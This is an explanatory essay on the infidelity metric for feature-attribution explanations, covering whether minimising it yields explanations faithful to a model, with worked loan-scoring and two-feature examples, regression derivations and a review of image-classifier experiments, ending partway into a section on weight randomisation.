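# Does minimising infidelity make an attribution explanation faithful to the model?

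## What infidelity measures, and why it might track faithfulness

An attribution explanation scores each input feature of a machine-learning model by how much it contributed to one output. Engineers use these explanations for models that are too complex to read directly, such as deep neural networks. In an image classifier, the features are pixels, and software usually displays the scores as a heatmap, with the strongest colours on the highest-scoring pixels. Dozens of methods compute attributions, and they often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the field, cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

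Infidelity is a measure for choosing among such rival explanations. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2019) defines it as the average squared error from using the scores to predict how the output changes when the input changes, so lower is better. The paper suggests that explanations that minimise infidelity would be faithful to the model, meaning roughly that they would accurately represent how the model reaches its output.

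### A loan score with three features

Suppose a bank scores loan applicants with the model f(x) = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + x₃, where x₁ is annual income and x₂ is debt, both in tens of thousands of dollars, and x₃ is years in the current job. An applicant who earns $40,000, owes $10,000 and has held the job for two years has the input x = (4, 1, 2) and the score 8 − 3 + 2 = 7. An attribution for this score, written φ, is a vector of three numbers. The obvious candidate is (2, −3, 1), the model's coefficients.

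One way to check a candidate is to change, or perturb, the input and see whether the score changes as the attribution implies. A common perturbation replaces a feature with its baseline, a reference value that represents the feature's absence. The baseline might be zero, a black pixel, the population average or a blurred copy of the image. In the loan example, it is zero for every feature, which is natural for debt but rather odd for income.

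The formula for infidelity is

INFD(φ) = E[(Iᵀφ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

The vector I holds the amount that the perturbation subtracts from each feature, so x − I is the perturbed input and f(x) − f(x − I) is the actual fall in the output. The predicted fall is Iᵀφ = I₁φ₁ + I₂φ₂ + I₃φ₃, the sum of the amount subtracted from each feature times that feature's score. The formula squares the difference between the actual and predicted falls. E is the average over perturbations drawn from a distribution μ that the user chooses.

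Let μ set exactly one feature to zero, choosing each with probability one third. The table compares the model's coefficients with a second attribution, (1, −3, 3), which gives the job too much credit and income too little.

| Feature set to zero | I | Actual fall in score | Fall predicted from (2, −3, 1) | Fall predicted from (1, −3, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | (4, 0, 0) | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Debt | (0, 1, 0) | −3 | −3 | −3 |
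| Years in job | (0, 0, 2) | 2 | 2 | 6 |

The first attribution has no errors, so its infidelity is 0. The second is wrong by 4 points on both income and the job, so its infidelity is (16 + 0 + 16)/3, or about 10.7.

Infidelity depends on the size of the scores as well as their proportions. Doubling the correct attribution to (4, −6, 2) keeps the features in the right order and proportions but raises the infidelity to 77/3, about 25.7, which is worse than that of the attribution with the wrong proportions. The *Metrics* documentation for Captum, a widely used PyTorch library, describes an optional correction that multiplies the predicted changes by the constant that best fits them to the actual changes. For the doubled attribution, that constant is one half, and the infidelity returns to 0.

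It also matters whether the scores are slopes or contributions. The vector (2, −3, 1) gives points per unit of each feature. Multiplying it by the applicant's values gives (8, −3, 2), the points each feature contributed relative to the zero baseline. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Ceolini and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with two investments that grow into a capital of 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. For an investor deciding where to put the next dollar, the slopes are the relevant scores, and they favour the second investment. But with $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second, the contributions are $105,000 and $10,000, so the order reverses. The infidelity formula uses slopes directly. For contributions, I becomes a row of ones and zeros marking the features that the perturbation removes.

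Nobody can try every perturbation on a large model, so software averages over a sample, and the user chooses the distribution to sample from. Yeh and colleagues list several options: moving the whole input to a baseline, moving a subset of features to it, adding random noise to the baseline, or drawing from several baselines. For images they also proposed removing square patches, since the neighbours of a single missing pixel still carry most of its information. Quantus, another toolkit, lists infidelity under "Faithfulness" and by default blacks out square patches, with ten samples per image. A score computed this way measures something different from a score computed with small random noise, though both are called infidelity.

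Infidelity generalises two older measures, completeness and sensitivity-n. Completeness requires the contributions of all features to add up to the difference between the output and the output at the baseline. Sensitivity-n, which Ancona and colleagues proposed, applies the same requirement to every subset of n features, and in practice scores an attribution by the correlation between predicted and actual changes. Infidelity replaces the correlation with a squared error and allows any distribution of perturbations. This freedom matters because completeness alone is a weak requirement. The faulty attribution (1, −3, 3) satisfies it, with contributions of 4, −3 and 6 that add up to 7.

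### Two senses of faithfulness

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the usual definition of faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation "reflects the true reasoning process of the model". Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. To show how much the two can differ, they imagine a system that displays heatmaps over text. The heatmap highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon do better at their task with these heatmaps, because the sensible-looking ones accompany correct answers, but the highlighted words would have nothing to do with how the model decided. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore hold that a test of faithfulness should not involve human judgement of an explanation's quality. Infidelity meets that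 condition because it is computed from only the model and the attribution scores.

The distinction matters legally in lending. American creditors who turn down an applicant must state their principal reasons, and the official interpretation of the rules requires those reasons to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, read this as requiring faithfulness. Otherwise, a creditor could give an innocuous reason for a denial that was actually based on a protected characteristic.

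However, "reasoning process" is ambiguous. Behavioural faithfulness is accuracy about how the output responds to changes in the input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) used this sense in *Why Should I Trust You?*, which introduced LIME, a method that queries the model on altered copies of an input and fits a simple model to the outputs by weighted squared error. They asked that an explanation be "locally faithful", meaning that it should match how the model behaves near the input. Shanklin and colleagues also define faithfulness by behaviour.

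Mechanistic faithfulness means accurately describing the internal computation that produces the output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call it explanatory faithfulness and say that, at each layer, the explanation's intermediate values should closely match the network's. Matching the final outputs with a different algorithm is not enough under this definition. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, observe that methods that explain a trained model from outside typically aim only for behavioural faithfulness. An attribution is a list of scores with no intermediate steps to compare, so it can at most be right about which inputs the computation depends on and how strongly.

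In the loan example, suppose a second bank's program first computes a = x₁ + x₃, as a crude estimate of the applicant's age, and then returns a + x₁ − 3x₂. The result is 2x₁ − 3x₂ + x₃ for every applicant, the same as the first bank's. The attribution (2, −3, 1) therefore has zero infidelity for both programs and is behaviourally faithful to both. But it does not show that the second program estimates age, which an applicant or a regulator might want to know.

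### The argument and its assumptions

The case for treating low infidelity as a sign of faithfulness runs as follows.

1. A faithful explanation should allow its reader to predict how the model's output responds to changes in the input.
2. Infidelity measures the error in those predictions.
3. Therefore, choosing the attribution that minimises infidelity should yield a faithful explanation.

When Yeh and colleagues introduce a test with randomised weights, they say one might expect that "explanations that minimize infidelity will naturally be faithful to the ...". But elsewhere in the paper they warn that the measure "may not capture all the desiderata of a successful explanation".

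Premise 1 has wide support, including outside research on attributions. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses it to test the explanations that language models write of their own answers. A second model sees a question and the first model's answer, then guesses how the first model will answer a similar question, once with the written explanation and once without. Across 18 models, the explanations produced between 11% and 37% of the possible improvement in these guesses. This supports the idea that explanations can carry predictive information, but it doesn't show whether the most predictive explanation is also the most faithful.

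That gap is logical, because Premise 1 makes good prediction a requirement for faithfulness while the conclusion treats it as sufficient. An attribution with high infidelity has failed a reasonable test, provided that its scores were meant to predict output changes. Shanklin and colleagues point out that an attribution does not specify how its scores should be read, so a reader may also take them as a ranking of features or as a way to pick out the few that matter most. As a ranking, the doubled attribution (4, −6, 2) is flawless. The argument needs three further assumptions to get from low infidelity to faithfulness.

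Infidelity needs perturbations that would expose a wrong attribution. If μ always removes income and years in the job together, or else debt alone, the actual falls in the loan score are 10 and −3. The correct attribution predicts both, and so does the faulty (1, −3, 3), because its two errors cancel, so both attributions have zero infidelity. Potyka, Yin and Toni (2022), in *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness*, describe a more troubling case of the same kind. A credit model has learned to give low scores to everyone from an ethnic group whose members mostly have low incomes. An explanation that mentions only income may approximate this model well while making it look unbiased. They add that sampling only realistic applicants makes the problem worse, since realistic data rarely separate the two features. Mayne and colleagues, by contrast, criticise tests that insert random words or make incoherent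 edits, and they draw their comparison questions from real records that differ from the original in at most two features. The two concerns conflict because the perturbations that best separate correlated features are often the ones that produce unnatural inputs.

The argument also needs the model to be nearly linear over the chosen perturbations. Infidelity adds up one term per feature, so it cannot account for features that act jointly. Suppose the bank awards one extra point to applicants who supply both a payslip and a tax return. Removing either document loses the point, and removing both loses only that same point. Scores of 1 and 1 fit the single removals but predict a loss of 2 when both documents are removed. Scores of ½ and ½ correctly predict a loss of 1 for removing both, but predict a loss of only ½ for removing either one. No pair of scores fits all three cases, so even the attribution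 with the least infidelity is wrong in at least one. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged the same limit for LIME, noting that there may be no faithful linear explanation where a model is highly non-linear even close to the input. How often this is a problem depends on the model. Ancona and colleagues found that on a very shallow network trained to judge the sentiment of film reviews, all the methods they compared gave equivalent attributions and predicted the output changes almost perfectly. On Inception V3, a far deeper image classifier, the gradient-based methods often got even the sign of the change wrong.

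Finally, infidelity can track faithfulness only if the model's outputs reveal its decision process. Jacovi and Goldberg found that much of the work on faithfulness relies on a premise of this kind, which they called the model assumption: two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. They present it as a working assumption of the field and don't defend it, and the two banks' programs violate it. The infidelity formula uses only the model's outputs, f(x) and f(x − I), so any two programs with identical outputs give every attribution the same infidelity, however they compute those outputs. This doesn't matter to someone who wants to know how the score would respond to a smaller debt, but no choice of perturbations to the three inputs can show whether the program estimates the applicant's age along the way.

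## The explanation that minimises infidelity

Finding the attribution with the lowest infidelity is a linear regression problem. Each perturbation supplies one data point. The amounts subtracted from the features are the predictors, the resulting fall in the output is the response, and the attribution scores are the coefficients to fit. The regression has no intercept, because subtracting nothing from the input does not change the output. It has an exact solution, so one can calculate the attribution that minimises infidelity for a given model, input and perturbation distribution μ.

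### Solving for the scores

Let Δ = f(x) − f(x − I) be the fall in the output under the perturbation I. Expanding the square in the definition of infidelity gives

INFD(φ) = φᵀMφ − 2φᵀb + c

where M = E[IIᵀ], b = E[IΔ] and c = E[Δ²]. M is a matrix with one row and one column per feature, and its entry in row i and column j is the average product of the amounts subtracted from features i and j. The vector b holds, for each feature, the average product of the amount subtracted and the fall in the output. The first term equals E[(Iᵀφ)²], which can't be negative, so the expression never curves downwards and is lowest where its derivative, 2Mφ − 2b, equals zero. If M has an inverse, exactly one attribution meets that condition:

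φ* = M⁻¹b = E[IIᵀ]⁻¹ E[I(f(x) − f(x − I))]

*Faithful Explanations for Deep Graph Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2022) gives the solution in this form. In the loan example, where μ sets one feature at a time to zero, M has 16/3, 1/3 and 4/3 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and b is (32/3, −1, 4/3). Dividing each entry of b by the matching diagonal entry gives (2, −3, 1), the model's coefficients.

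The residual infidelity is c − bᵀφ*. Any other attribution φ adds (φ − φ*)ᵀM(φ − φ*) to it, so an error in a feature's score increases infidelity more when μ makes large changes to that feature. The faulty attribution (1, −3, 3) adds 16/3 for income and 16/3 for the job, and together these are its whole infidelity of 10.7.

Yeh and colleagues write the same solution differently:

φ* = E[IIᵀ]⁻¹ E[IIᵀ IG(I)]

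Here IG(I) is the average gradient of f along the straight line from the perturbed input x − I to the original x. Along this line the output changes at the rate Iᵀ∇f, and adding up these changes gives IᵀIG(I) = f(x) − f(x − I). Replacing this fall in the output with IᵀIG(I) turns the regression formula into the paper's.

Integrated Gradients, a popular attribution method, multiplies the average gradient by the distance from a baseline. Yeh and colleagues therefore describe φ* as a smoothed version of Integrated Gradients, with the matrices IIᵀ as weights. They note that any other vector with the same product IᵀIG(I) would work as well, so this reading is optional. The regression form needs only the model's outputs, so it also works for decision trees, which have no useful gradients, and for models that the user can only query.

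### When the perturbations leave the scores undetermined

M has no inverse if some nonzero vector v satisfies Iᵀv = 0 for every perturbation that μ can produce. Adding a multiple of v to an attribution then changes none of its predictions, so the least-infidelity explanation is not unique. This happened earlier, when μ removed either income and years in the job together or debt alone. The perturbations are (4, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 0), and v = (1, 0, −2) gives zero for both. Every attribution of the form (2 + t, −3, 1 − 2t) therefore has zero infidelity, including the faulty (1, −3, 3), where t = −1.

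Software usually chooses among the tied vectors in one of two ways. It can replace the inverse with a pseudo-inverse, which picks the shortest vector, or add a small constant to the diagonal of M, which penalises large scores and leads to nearly the same choice. Yeh and colleagues report that this makes the explanations much more stable. But the preference for short vectors comes from the software, not the model. For this applicant, the shortest vector happens to be the correct one, (2, −3, 1). If the same applicant had held the job for four years, the shortest vector would be (1.5, −3, 1.5).

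Images often have this problem. If the baseline is black, removing a black pixel changes nothing, so that pixel's row in M is all zeros. Yeh and colleagues found that this always happens with MNIST, a set of handwritten digits on black backgrounds. They solved instead for each pixel's contribution, which is its entry in φ multiplied by its entry in x, and used a vector z of ones and zeros to mark the removed pixels. E[zzᵀ] can have an inverse even when M does not.

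The two regressions can differ, however, because the original fixes a black pixel's contribution at its score times zero, while the rewritten one can give it any value that improves the fit. Suppose the output is the product of two white pixels, each with the value 1, and a third pixel is black. If μ removes the first white pixel, the second, or all three pixels, the output falls by 1 each time. The contributions 1, 1 and −1 predict all three falls exactly, even though the black pixel had no effect on any of them.

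A matrix that has an inverse in theory can also cause numerical problems in practice. Wang and colleagues found that a regression of this type was numerically unstable because some eigenvalues were almost zero, meaning that the perturbations barely distinguished some attributions from others. They discarded directions whose singular values, which measure how much the data vary along each direction, were below 0.0001. Size is another obstacle. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, a standard size for image classifiers, has 50,176 features if each pixel counts as one, so M has about 2.5 billion entries. For ImageNet photographs, Yeh and colleagues grouped pixels into two-by-two blocks, which cuts the number of entries by a factor of sixteen.

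### Recovering a linear model

The argument for minimising infidelity is strongest when the model is linear over the perturbed inputs. Suppose f(x) − f(x − I) = Iᵀβ for every perturbation I in μ, where β is the vector of true coefficients. Then b = E[I(Iᵀβ)] = Mβ. If the perturbations span all directions, M has an inverse and φ* = M⁻¹Mβ = β. The predictions Iᵀβ match the output changes exactly, so the infidelity is zero. This result does not depend on how the model behaves on other inputs.

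Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, propose this kind of recovery as a test for attribution methods. When the model is simple enough to serve as the explanation, the method should return the model. They fitted a linear regression with 20 features to World Health Organization data on life expectancy and explained its predictions for 100 test cases. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, returned the model's coefficients. LIME, Integrated Gradients and three other methods returned the coefficients multiplied by the input values. Han and colleagues count this as a failure, though these products are the correct contributions relative to a zero baseline, and a small change to the regression converts them to slopes.

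An explanation can have zero infidelity even when the model is nonlinear. Take f(x) = sin(πx) at x = 1, with a baseline of 0. The output is 0 at both points, so an attribution of 0 exactly predicts the effect of removing the feature. But the slope at x = 1 is −π, and the output is 1 at x = 0.5. Han and colleagues use similar sine functions to show that on-off perturbations can fail to identify a model even when the explanation is also allowed to be a sine function.

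Many neural networks are linear in small regions because they are built from ReLU units, which output either zero or their input. Wang and colleagues point out that these regions are usually tiny unless the training method enlarges them. They study graph neural networks, which make predictions about points in a graph, such as papers linked by citations, by passing information along the links. With the links held fixed, the output is locally linear in the features of the points. But when information travels two steps, its effect is multiplied by the strengths of both links, so with two or more message-passing layers the output is not locally linear in the links. Wang and colleagues therefore replaced the linear attribution with a polynomial.

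When f is not linear, the gradient still gives an upper bound on the minimum infidelity. If the curvature of f is at most L in the region that the perturbations cover, the gradient's error on a perturbation I is at most L‖I‖²/2. Its infidelity is therefore at most L²E[‖I‖⁴]/4, which is slightly tighter than the bound that Yeh and colleagues derive. The least-infidelity explanation can't have higher infidelity than the gradient, so it satisfies the same bound. Halving all the perturbations divides the bound by sixteen, so low infidelity is easy to achieve with small perturbations, but they test the explanation only on inputs close to the original.

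### Familiar methods as minimisers

Several attribution methods that began with quite different motivations turn out to minimise infidelity for some choice of μ.

| Perturbations in μ | Least-infidelity explanation |
|---|---|
| A tiny change to one feature at a time | The gradient |
| Normally distributed noise on all features | SmoothGrad |
| One feature at a time moved to the baseline | Occlusion |
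| Subsets moved to the baseline, with Shapley weights | Shapley values |
| The whole input moved to one baseline | Any attribution that satisfies completeness |

Occlusion scores a feature by removing it alone and recording the fall in the output. When each perturbation drawn from μ removes a single feature, M is diagonal and the regression splits into a separate problem for each feature. The solution for feature i is the fall in the output divided by the amount subtracted from the feature, and multiplying by that amount gives the occlusion score. As the amount shrinks towards zero, the ratio approaches the output's slope with respect to that feature, which is how Yeh and colleagues obtain the gradient.

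With independent normal noise of standard deviation σ on every feature, M is σ² times the identity matrix, so φ* = E[IΔ]/σ². By Stein's lemma, this equals the mean gradient over noisy copies of the input, which is SmoothGrad. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, proved the equivalence for a version of LIME that fits a linear model to noisy copies by least squares. *GLIME* (2023) contains the same result and adds that the explanation becomes the plain gradient as the noise shrinks to zero.

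Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout among players. A feature's Shapley value is its average effect on the output over all orders in which features can be added. Its link to regression is far from obvious. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), which introduced the SHAP family of methods, contains a theorem that a particular weighting of subsets makes the regression coefficients equal to the Shapley values, and *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025), a thesis, restates the theorem and proves it formally. With d features, the weight of a subset of s features is

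(d − 1) / (C(d, s) · s · (d − s))

where C(d, s) is the number of subsets of that size. With four features, each single feature and each trio has weight 1/4, and each pair has weight 1/8. The formula divides by zero when s = d, which amounts to an infinite weight on removing everything. No probability distribution has an infinite weight, so the claim that Shapley values minimise infidelity needs a small correction: they minimise it among attributions that satisfy completeness. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) notes that other weightings of the subsets also lead to recognisable coefficients.

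Moving the whole input to a single baseline is the weakest test in the table, because with only one perturbation the only requirement is completeness. Integrated Gradients meets this requirement, but infidelity with this μ gives no reason to prefer it to any other complete attribution. Han and colleagues derive Integrated Gradients from a different fitting problem, which matches the gradients of the model and the explanation instead of their outputs.

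Yeh and colleagues also obtained new methods by minimising infidelity for noisy baselines and for square patches. The noisy baselines produce an attribution that approximately satisfies completeness over many baselines. The square patches avoid the need to consider every subset of pixels, which would be impossible.

These equivalences support the idea that infidelity measures something people already wanted from explanations. They also make it harder to use infidelity to compare methods, because each method in the table has the lowest infidelity under its own perturbations. Han and colleagues saw this with a neural network trained on the life-expectancy data. Occlusion, LIME and Integrated Gradients were among the best explanations when tested by setting features to zero, but SmoothGrad and the gradient were among the best when tested by adding normal noise. They also prove a no-free-lunch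 theorem, under which no explanation is best for all perturbations if the model is too complex for the explanation to match.

### One model with several best explanations

A model with two features shows how the choice of μ changes the answer. Suppose we want to explain the output of f(a, b) = 2a + ab at (1, 1), which is 3, with a baseline of zero. Removing a reduces the output by 3, to 0, because both terms contain a. Removing b reduces it by 1, to 2, and removing both reduces it by 3, to 0. Both features have the value 1, so slopes and contributions are equal.

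If μ removes only one feature at a time, the attribution that minimises infidelity is (3, 1), with an infidelity of zero. It predicts that removing both features lowers the output by 4, which is 1 more than the actual fall, but infidelity doesn't include this error because μ never removes both together.

Now let μ remove a, b or both, each with probability one third. Multiplying the equations Mφ = b by 3 gives 2φ₁ + φ₂ = 6 and φ₁ + 2φ₂ = 4, whose solution is φ = (8/3, 2/3). This explanation predicts falls of 8/3 for removing a, 2/3 for removing b and 10/3 for removing both. Each prediction is wrong by 1/3, so the residual infidelity is 1/9.

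Shapley weighting gives the two single removals equal weight and forces the scores to add up to 3. The attribution that minimises infidelity under that constraint is (2.5, 0.5). The definition of the Shapley value gives the same scores, by averaging what a and b each add to the output over the two possible orders. a adds 2 if it comes first and 3 if it comes second, which averages to 2.5, and b adds 0 or 1, which averages to 0.5.

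| Attribution | Infidelity when μ removes one feature | Infidelity when μ removes one or both |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 0 | 1/3 |
| (8/3, 2/3) | 1/9 | 1/9 |
| (2.5, 0.5) | 1/4 | 1/6 |

The differences come from the term ab, which contributes one point that depends on both features, like the bank's extra point for supplying two documents. An attribution must count that point twice, split it, or do something in between. Suppose μ removes both features with probability w and each feature alone with probability (1 − w)/2. The attribution that minimises infidelity is then (3 − s, 1 − s), where s = 2w/(1 + 3w). As w rises from 0 towards 1, this attribution moves from (3, 1) towards the Shapley values.

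The residual infidelity in this family is w(1 − w)/(1 + 3w). It is zero at w = 0, reaches its maximum of 1/9 when the three removals are equally likely, and falls towards zero as w approaches 1. So a low residual can mean that μ is a weak test of the explanation. At w = 0.9, for instance, the residual is about 0.024, less than a quarter of the maximum, although the model is just as non-linear.

Each attribution is a correct answer to some question about the model's behaviour. Someone who wants to know what would happen if b alone were removed should use (3, 1). Someone who wants to divide the 3 points between the features without counting any twice has a reason to prefer (2.5, 0.5). Choosing between them requires deciding which changes matter, and that decision has to come before minimising infidelity.

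### Why smoothing can help

Many attribution methods don't solve the regression at all. The gradient, for example, describes the model at a single point, and it can change sharply from one input to the next. Yeh and colleagues show that averaging an explanation over nearby inputs can reduce its infidelity. They illustrate this with a function of two numbers, a and b, that is built like a staircase. Let n be the whole part of the distance |a − b|. Then

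f(a, b) = max(a, b) − n/2 if n is even
f(a, b) = min(a, b) + (n + 1)/2 if n is odd

At the point (20, 11.9), the distance is 8.1, so n = 8 and the output is 20 − 4 = 16. The gradient is (1, 0), which suggests that b doesn't affect the output. But raising b to 12.1 makes n odd, and the gradient becomes (0, 1). As b continues to rise, the output alternates between climbing and staying flat, switching each time b increases by 1, and has reached 18 by b = 15.9.

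The gradient predicts no change for this increase of 4 in b, so it is wrong by 2 and its squared error is 4. Averaging the gradient over a very large area gives about (0.5, 0.5), because half of the area has each gradient. This averaged explanation correctly predicts a rise of 2. Smoothing helps here because the perturbation is larger than the steps. For very small changes, the averaged explanation is less accurate than the gradient. Raising b by 0.05 leaves the output at 16, as the gradient predicts, while the average predicts a rise of 0.025.

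The general theorem compares the smoothed explanation at x with the original explanation at the neighbouring inputs z:

INFD(smoothed, at x) ≤ C₂/(1 − 2√C₁) × the average of INFD(original, at z)

Both constants depend on the errors made when the neighbours' explanations are used to predict the output changes at x. C₁ is the average squared difference between the true output changes at x and at its neighbours, divided by the average squared prediction error. It is small when the model behaves similarly across the neighbourhood but the explanations vary. C₂ is the square of the average prediction error, divided by the average squared prediction error. It is at most 1, and is small when the neighbours' errors have opposite signs and cancel out. The proof uses C₂ to bound the benefit from cancellation, and C₁ to bound the increase in error from judging each neighbour's explanation against the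 output changes at x instead of those at z.

Yeh and colleagues state the theorem for C₁ up to 1/√2, or about 0.71. That condition is too weak, because the factor 1 − 2√C₁ is positive only when C₁ is below 1/4. At 0.71 the bound on the squared error would be negative, which is impossible. A simple fix is to apply the triangle inequality to the same quantities, which gives the factor C₂/(1 − √C₁)², valid for any C₁ below 1.

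Even with the repair, the theorem guarantees an improvement only if the factor is below 1. If C₁ is 0.04, for example, the original version requires C₂ to be less than 0.6. The right-hand side is also an average over the neighbours, so it is a poor guide to the infidelity at x unless the two are similar. Yeh and colleagues say that they are usually very close.

They also tested how much smoothing is useful by averaging gradients on MNIST images over radii from 0.1 to 2.0. As the radius grew, infidelity fell at first and then gradually rose, while the explanations kept becoming more stable, changing less when the input changed slightly. Stability alone is a poor goal, since an explanation that gives the same scores for every input is perfectly stable. The equivalence with SmoothGrad suggests why there is a best radius. For normally distributed perturbations, the exact minimiser averages the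 gradient over noise of the same size as the perturbations. Less smoothing leaves out some of the region covered by perturbations drawn from μ, and more smoothing includes regions they rarely reach.

### Estimating the minimum from samples

Some perturbation distributions are small enough to enumerate. For an input with 20 features, removing one feature at a time takes 21 model evaluations, including one on the original input, and gives the exact infidelity. Removing every possible subset takes about a million evaluations, and normally distributed noise can take infinitely many values. In those cases researchers use random samples, a technique called Monte Carlo estimation. Yeh and colleagues used 20,000 samples to calculate each least-infidelity explanation and 1,000 to score an explanation, and reported averages over 50 images.

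Infidelity should be scored on samples that weren't used to fit the explanation. With fewer samples than features, a regression can usually fit every sampled output change exactly, whatever the model, so its infidelity on those samples is zero. A 224 by 224 image with one score per pixel has 50,176 features, so even 20,000 samples are too few to prevent this. Han and colleagues recommend separate sets of perturbations for fitting, tuning and testing, as in ordinary machine learning, and say that to their knowledge implementations of LIME don't do this.

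The number of samples needed depends on the method as well as the target. Agarwal and colleagues derived bounds for estimating the explanation that SmoothGrad and their version of LIME share. Under both bounds, halving the permitted error requires about four times as many samples. But SmoothGrad's bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, while the bound for LIME grows slightly faster than the number of features. This makes sense because SmoothGrad samples gradients, which contain information about every feature, while LIME samples outputs, which are single numbers. In their experiments, both methods needed far fewer samples than the bounds imply, and SmoothGrad still converged faster.

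Noise in the scores can also hide which explanation is better. In *The Directed Prediction Change*, Iselborn, Dembinsky and colleagues (2025) measured this noise on a network that classifies skin lesions as malignant or benign. They generated 640 perturbations per image and repeatedly calculated infidelity from random selections of 20 to 640 of them. The estimates varied so much that different attribution methods overlapped and were hard to tell apart without large samples. The true noise is larger than this spread, because the selections shared many of the same perturbations.

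Their alternative replaces features with a baseline in order of their scores, without random sampling, and records the change in the output at each step. It does this once from the highest score down and once from the lowest up. An existing measure, prediction change, follows the same procedure but assumes that removing an important feature should lower the output, which is wrong for slopes. For example, if an applicant earns less than the average and the baseline is the average, replacing the income raises it, and a positive slope correctly implies a higher loan score. Their alternative, a directed version of prediction change, therefore accounts for the sign of each feature's attribution and the direction in which the replacement moved the feature.

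On the skin-lesion network, this took 40 model evaluations per explanation instead of 640. The mean running time fell from 4,925 seconds to 594, a speedup of 8.3, and the median speedup was 9.9. Iselborn and colleagues then compared infidelity with directed prediction change on 4,744 configurations of seven attribution methods, using a linear model and a neural network for each of two datasets, skin lesions and home-equity credit. A good explanation has low infidelity and high directed prediction change, so the two measures should correlate negatively if they agree. With LIME left out, the rank correlations ranged from −0.42 to −0.71. For LIME alone, they were −0.07 on the linear skin-lesion model, +0.70 on the credit network, and −0.83 and −0.64 on the other two models.

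Iselborn and colleagues attribute the exceptions to weaknesses of infidelity. Most LIME configurations had nearly identical infidelity, so small differences could reorder them. Some configurations had shrunk all their scores almost to zero, and infidelity ranked these last, below explanations that were wrong but looked plausible. Iselborn and colleagues prefer the directed measure's ranking because users would easily recognise an empty explanation as a failure. However, the near-zero scores were the worst predictions of output changes, so infidelity ranked them correctly by its own definition.

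The directed measure is best treated as a separate test, not a faster way to calculate infidelity. It uses only the order and signs of the scores, so unlike infidelity, it can't distinguish the correct loan attribution (2, −3, 1) from its double (4, −6, 2). Iselborn and colleagues also found it less accurate on images, where each step replaces many pixels at once and their effects may have opposite signs.

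## The original tests: randomised weights and human guesses

The first experimental evidence for the claim came from the 2019 paper in which Yeh and colleagues defined infidelity. They compared the infidelity of several explanations of image classifiers, randomised part of a network to see whether its explanations would change, and had people guess from heatmaps which part of an image a model had relied on. A least-infidelity explanation did well in all three experiments. However, the guessing and randomisation experiments used different perturbations, so they tested different least-infidelity explanations.

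### Infidelity scores on image classifiers

Yeh and colleagues used MNIST digits, CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet photographs. Their main perturbation set a random square patch of the image to zero. The patches measured up to 10 by 10 pixels on MNIST, up to 15 by 15 on CIFAR-10, and between 10 by 10 and 30 by 30 on ImageNet. Square is their name for the explanation that minimises infidelity for these patches.

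| Explanation | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2.38 | 15.99 | 0.25 |
| Gradient, smoothed | 1.89 | 13.94 | 0.24 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.88 | 16.03 | 0.24 |
| Integrated Gradients, smoothed | 1.72 | 15.90 | 0.23 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 2.38 | 15.99 | 0.15 |
| Guided Backpropagation, smoothed | 1.88 | 13.93 | 0.15 |
| SHAP | 1.20 | 5.78 | – |
| Square | 0.46 | 2.27 | 0.04 |

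Guided Backpropagation computes the gradient but discards negative values at the network's ReLU units during the backward pass. SHAP has no ImageNet score because the regression that estimates Shapley values produced only noise on images of that size.

Yeh and colleagues note that Square was bound to have the lowest infidelity in the table, apart from sampling error, because it minimises infidelity. When they switched to the perturbations that define Shapley values, SHAP had the lowest infidelity. With noisy baselines on MNIST, the method that minimises infidelity for those perturbations had the lowest, at 0.51, followed by smoothed Integrated Gradients at 1.52.

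The sizes of the gaps are more informative than the ranking. Yeh and colleagues multiplied each explanation by its best-fitting constant before computing its infidelity, so the overall size of its scores doesn't affect the results in the table. The constant can be zero, so no explanation can do worse than one that scores every feature zero. On CIFAR-10, the gradient and both versions of Integrated Gradients all have an infidelity of about 16, although they use different calculations. They are probably close to that ceiling, and if so, they were almost useless for predicting how the model's output would change when a patch was removed. Much better predictions were possible, since Square's infidelity was about a seventh of theirs.

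Comparisons between models are harder to interpret. Yeh and colleagues repeated the MNIST test on a network trained to resist adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image designed to cause errors. The gradient's infidelity fell from 2.42 to 0.36, and Square's fell by a similar factor, from 0.46 to 0.06. Yeh and colleagues conclude that this kind of training makes gradient explanations more faithful. But infidelity is in squared units of the model's output, so if the new network's outputs change less when a patch is removed, infidelity falls for every explanation, even one that consists only of zeros.

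Yeh and colleagues also argue from how plausible the heatmaps look. In one photograph, Square was the only explanation to highlight a whole bannister, and they describe its more consistent focus on the object as "more faithful to the model". But a network might recognise a bannister partly from the stairs beside it, and a faithful heatmap would then highlight the stairs too.

### Randomising the final layer

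An explanation of a trained network should depend on what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this by replacing a network's weights with random ones, explaining the same image again and comparing the two heatmaps. The test is useful because an image can look like a sensible explanation of a classifier's decision without involving the classifier. An edge detector, for example, can produce such an image just by outlining the objects in a picture.

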